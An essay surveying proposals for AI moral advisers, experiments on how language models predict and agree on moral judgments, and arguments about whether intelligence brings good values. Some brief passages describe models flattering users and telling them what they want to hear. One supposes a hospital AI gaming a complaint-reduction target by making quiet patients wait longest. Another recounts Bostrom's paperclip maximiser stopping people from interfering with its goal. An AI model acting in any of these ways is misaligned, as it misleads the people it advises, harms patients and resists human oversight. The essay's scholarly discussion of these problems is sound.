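### Advisers that borrow the user's values

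*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) develops an early proposal for using these strengths. It starts with someone who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish in each bin goes. The proposed adviser would ask her what she cares about, gather the facts, and tell her which option best fits her values. The adviser is based on Firth's ideal observer, but the user supplies the moral criteria, so a Catholic and a utilitarian could get different advice about the same act.

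This design corrects factual errors without requiring the AI to have the right values, but it doesn't correct the user's mistaken values. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that the adviser would serve a psychopath as well as a saint, so they would add "moral filters", chosen with the help of moral experts, which might stop it from ever recommending killing or theft. Somebody then has to decide which values to build into the filters. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that surprising advice would make people reconsider. For example, a utilitarian who learns that she should give away half her income might give a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian.

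Later proposals give the AI a larger role. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, combine principles that people supply with patterns that a machine learns from human judgments, and use the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, object that earlier proposals for AI advisers, including Giubilini and Savulescu's, treated a person's values as fixed. They propose a language model that would infer a user's changing values from her writing, conversations and behaviour. But behaviour is ambiguous evidence of values. If a user says she cares about animals but buys cheap chicken every week, the model would have to infer whether her purchases reflect her values or only show how often she fails to live up to them.

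Others want the AI to give fewer verdicts. Giubilini and colleagues describe a "Socratic" assistant, proposed by Lara and Deckers, that would question a user's facts and logic and let her reach her own conclusion. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) argues that an adviser improves people's motives by inspiring them to act well rather than merely telling them what to do. Kim and Ahn built a system in which several language models propose principles, argue against one another and revise an initial judgment (*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, 2026).

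### When does knowledge help?

More knowledge will correct a verdict only under certain conditions:

- The error came from a false or missing factual belief.
- Someone can find out the fact.
- The AI reports it faithfully.
- Whoever turns the fact into a verdict, whether the AI or its user, has values that are sound enough to use it.

If the minister choosing between a hospital and vaccines gives her own citizens too much weight, learning more about the vaccines won't correct her mistake.

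Wide reading also can't supply a fact that nobody has discovered. In 1980, an AI that had read every medical journal would have found warnings about giving opiates to newborns, but not Anand's trial, which he had not yet run. It might therefore have made the same mistake as the doctors.

Even when an AI knows the facts, it may tell users what they want to hear. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research showing that language models tend to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. The landlord who asks about the scratched floor may hear that he is being reasonable, and so may his tenant. So an AI with no stake in a dispute can still favour whoever is asking. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) finds that nudges move models' moral answers towards the wrong verdict about as readily as towards the right one.

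### Two errors that cancel

Correcting a factual mistake can make a verdict worse if the mistake was offsetting a mistaken value. Suppose a donation would reduce Nora's own good by 1.5 units and increase a stranger's by 2, and suppose that a stranger's good should count as much as her own. Then she should give. Nora counts strangers' good at half, but a charity's brochure has convinced her that the stranger would gain 4 units. She values that gain at 4 × 0.5 = 2 units, which is more than 1.5, so she gives. If she learned the true figure, she would value the gain at 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit and would not give.

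An honest AI now tells her the true figure. The donation is worth only 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit to her, so she stops giving. The table shows what the donation is worth to her under each combination of belief and value.

| | Counts strangers at half | Counts strangers fully |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the donation brings 4 units | 2, so she gives | 4, so she gives |
| Knows it brings 2 units | 1, so she doesn't give | 2, so she gives |

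Nora reaches the wrong verdict only when she knows the truth and still undervalues strangers. An adviser that works from the user's values would count this as a success, because she now acts in line with her own values.

The truth can help even if her values aren't perfect. Once she knows that the donation brings 2 units, she will give if she counts a stranger's good at more than 1.5 ÷ 2 = 75% of her own. Suppose she counts it at 80%, but a cynical article has convinced her that the donation brings only 1 unit. The donation is then worth 0.8 units to her, less than the 1.5 she would give up, so she keeps her money. When she learns the true figure, the donation is worth 1.6 units to her, and she gives.

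Better prediction also makes an agent with bad aims more effective. Someone trying to do harm could use a forecast of the later effects of acts A and B to choose the worse one, and would on average do as much extra harm as a well-meaning person using the same forecast would do extra good. An aim can be bad without being malicious. If a hospital tells an AI to reduce complaints, the AI may learn to predict which patients won't complain and make them wait longest.

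### Predicting what a person wants

Many verdicts depend on what somebody wants, and AI systems can predict this to some extent. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a 2025 project that used surveys of 2,058 Americans to build a "digital twin" of each person, a model meant to answer new questions as that person would. The twins' accuracy was about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. This implies that people scored about 0.82 (0.72 ÷ 0.88) when compared with themselves.

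A model can score well without knowing much about a person by predicting what most people would say, like the stranger who always guessed "yes" about the stroke drug. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested how well digital twins predicted the differences between people on each question. Detailed personal information helped, but the correlation between predictions and actual answers was only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models with low average error on personality questionnaires made predictions close to the population average.

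In a direct test of moral preferences, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then had them predict that person's other decisions. The examples hardly improved the predictions. Yet a small neural network fitted to the same examples predicted about 82% of decisions correctly in one version of the task and 76% in another. The 20 decisions therefore contained enough information to predict most of the others, but the language models made little use of it.

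Such predictions could help when patients can't speak for themselves, since relatives often predict their wishes wrongly. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that there is often no medically best option, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to models that learn from a patient's messages and other digital records, because her family can read any records that show what she wanted. Without such records, the model will at best predict what similar people want, while its output appears to reflect her own wishes.

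A model might infer more than this objection assumes, because it can process thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. But a family would have trouble telling a real inference from a plausible guess. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' wishes better or worse than relatives do, and about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably.

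### Do more capable models agree?

If knowledge leads to shared moral verdicts, we might expect more capable models to move closer to people and to one another. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models on thousands of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. He measured how much weight each model gave to nine factors, such as age and the number of people, and compared the results with average human weights from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions. The gap between model and human weights was about 21% smaller for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the gap.

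A model can move closer to the human average without its moral verdicts becoming more accurate. People in the Moral Machine experiment tended to spare those of high social status, so a model could match them better by acquiring the same prejudice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models exaggerate human preferences, choosing almost the same way every time where people are more divided.

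*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports the opposite result with different questions. Kirgis had models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a student copying in an exam or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Most models judged unfairness more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did, and disloyalty less harshly. For nearly every developer, the larger and more capable models' ratings differed more from the public's. More capable models can therefore agree with the public more on some moral questions and less on others.

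Models often agree with one another. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models from American and Chinese developers showed almost identical patterns of values across 3,000 everyday dilemmas, while 47 people varied widely. But this similarity seems to be a correlation across ten summary scores for each model, so two models could match on these and still choose differently in many individual cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared individual verdicts and found that leading models agreed with one another 91% of the time, versus 88% for people. The models tended to give different moral grounds from people, even when their verdicts matched.

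Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they learn from much of the same text and so their judgments aren't independent. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) suggests this overlap as a reason why models rating school lessons agreed more with one another than with trained experts.

Models agree much less about contested cases. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) selected 1,000 disputes that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate these disputes in pairs. Before debating, Claude and GPT agreed on 66% of cases, and Gemini agreed with each of the others on about 53%.

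The models also cited different values. GPT more often mentioned personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two put more weight on empathy and dialogue. When two models agreed on a verdict, their explanations shared more values, about three out of five. In debates that began with disagreement, the overlap in values grew by 30–60% when the models reached consensus and by 6–17% when they didn't.

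This fits the idea that shared values produce shared verdicts, but a model that changes its verdict may just adopt the reasons that go with the new verdict. The format of the debate mattered too. When the models answered in turn, Claude and GPT agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only about 40% if GPT did. Changing the order gave neither model new facts about the dispute. These models are now old, and newer ones that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

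### Where a model's values come from

A language model is first trained to predict huge amounts of text, from which it learns what Catholics, utilitarians and slaveholders have said about right and wrong. This knowledge doesn't determine which of those views it will express. Developers then train it further, rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that fit written principles. Two companies could start with the same model, hire groups of raters with opposing views on euthanasia, and end up with models that have the same factual knowledge but give opposite verdicts on it.

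Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for this process inside 14 models. They found that models form distinct internal representations of concerns such as care and loyalty while learning to predict text, and that later training selectively changes them. Strengthening one of these representations while a model was running shifted its moral answers in predictable ways, even though the model received no new information about the cases.

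Designers have less control over the ethics of present systems than Lu (2026) implies in *Meta-ethics and AI*, which concludes that those ethics are an extension of the designers' own. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models develop coherent values and don't just repeat the biases in their training data. Such values still come from training, even if nobody chose them. They can also change between successive releases of the same model, as *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found.

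The language of a question can change a model's verdict. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in six languages, comparing their answers in each language with the majority judgments of people who had answered in that language. The models scored 0.75 out of 1 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. Part of the gap may come from the models' weaker Hindi, but the same model, with the same knowledge, still gives different advice to a person who asks in Hindi whether to report a colleague.

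### Why ethics is harder to check than mathematics

AI systems have proved difficult theorems, but that doesn't necessarily mean they can settle difficult moral questions. A mathematician doesn't have to trust an AI's proof, because if the AI writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. Developers can also use such checks in training, by rewarding a model only when its proof is valid.

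There is no agreed check of this kind for a moral verdict. If an AI concludes that Nora should count strangers fully, we can ask whether people agree, but people may be wrong. We can compare its answer with those of other models, but they have similar training. We can also check whether its principles are consistent, but Caligula's principles are consistent too. Kim and Ahn faced this problem when they evaluated their adviser. Versions that used several models scored higher for justifying their advice and fitting ethical norms, but AI models within the system gave the scores, and Kim and Ahn say the scores don't show whether the advice was morally right.

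Mathematics also has premises that nobody proves. Geometers who make different assumptions about parallel lines reach different theorems, but they needn't quarrel, because each can study both geometries. But a hospital with only one course of a drug can't give it to both Ruth and Sam, so it has to act on one view of what matters.

An AI can check some parts of moral reasoning. It can verify Nora's arithmetic, correct her figure for the donation, and point out if she condemns in others what she excuses in herself. It can't check in the same way whether strangers should get half weight or full weight.

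### Will intelligence bring good values?

Optimists expect knowledge and reflection to make values converge. If careful reasoning can discover moral truths, as Parfit believed, a better reasoner should discover more of them. Takemoto found that larger models varied less in how closely they matched people, and suggests that they may be converging on a more universal moral outlook. He adds that they may only be getting more consistent.

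Lu compares an imagined future AI that works out its own moral principles with AlphaGo, a program that found moves in the board game Go that human champions then studied. He uses the comparison to argue that such an AI would have its own ethics, not that its ethics would be true. Go players can tell that AlphaGo's strange moves were good because it won. An AI with strange moral principles might understand morality better than we do or might be badly wrong, and we would have no result like a win to judge its principles by.

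Sceptics think an AI could become far more intelligent without becoming any kinder. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human suffering better than any doctor and use that knowledge only to stop people from getting in its way.

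The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a general intelligence could also reflect on its goals, and so might give up making paperclips. It could ask whether to give them up, but if it answered by its present standards, it would decide against caring about people because that would mean fewer paperclips. Reflection would change its goal only if it already cared about something else, or if some moral truths can motivate any rational being, whatever it wants.

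Bostrom's claim means that we can't infer an AI's values from its intelligence. Even an AI that could work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and act on it would do so only if it aimed to. An AI that could predict which donors would regret a donation might use the prediction to warn them, or to decide whom to ask for money. But the claim is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that an AI trained on human writing is likely to have monstrous aims, and present models share many ordinary human judgments.
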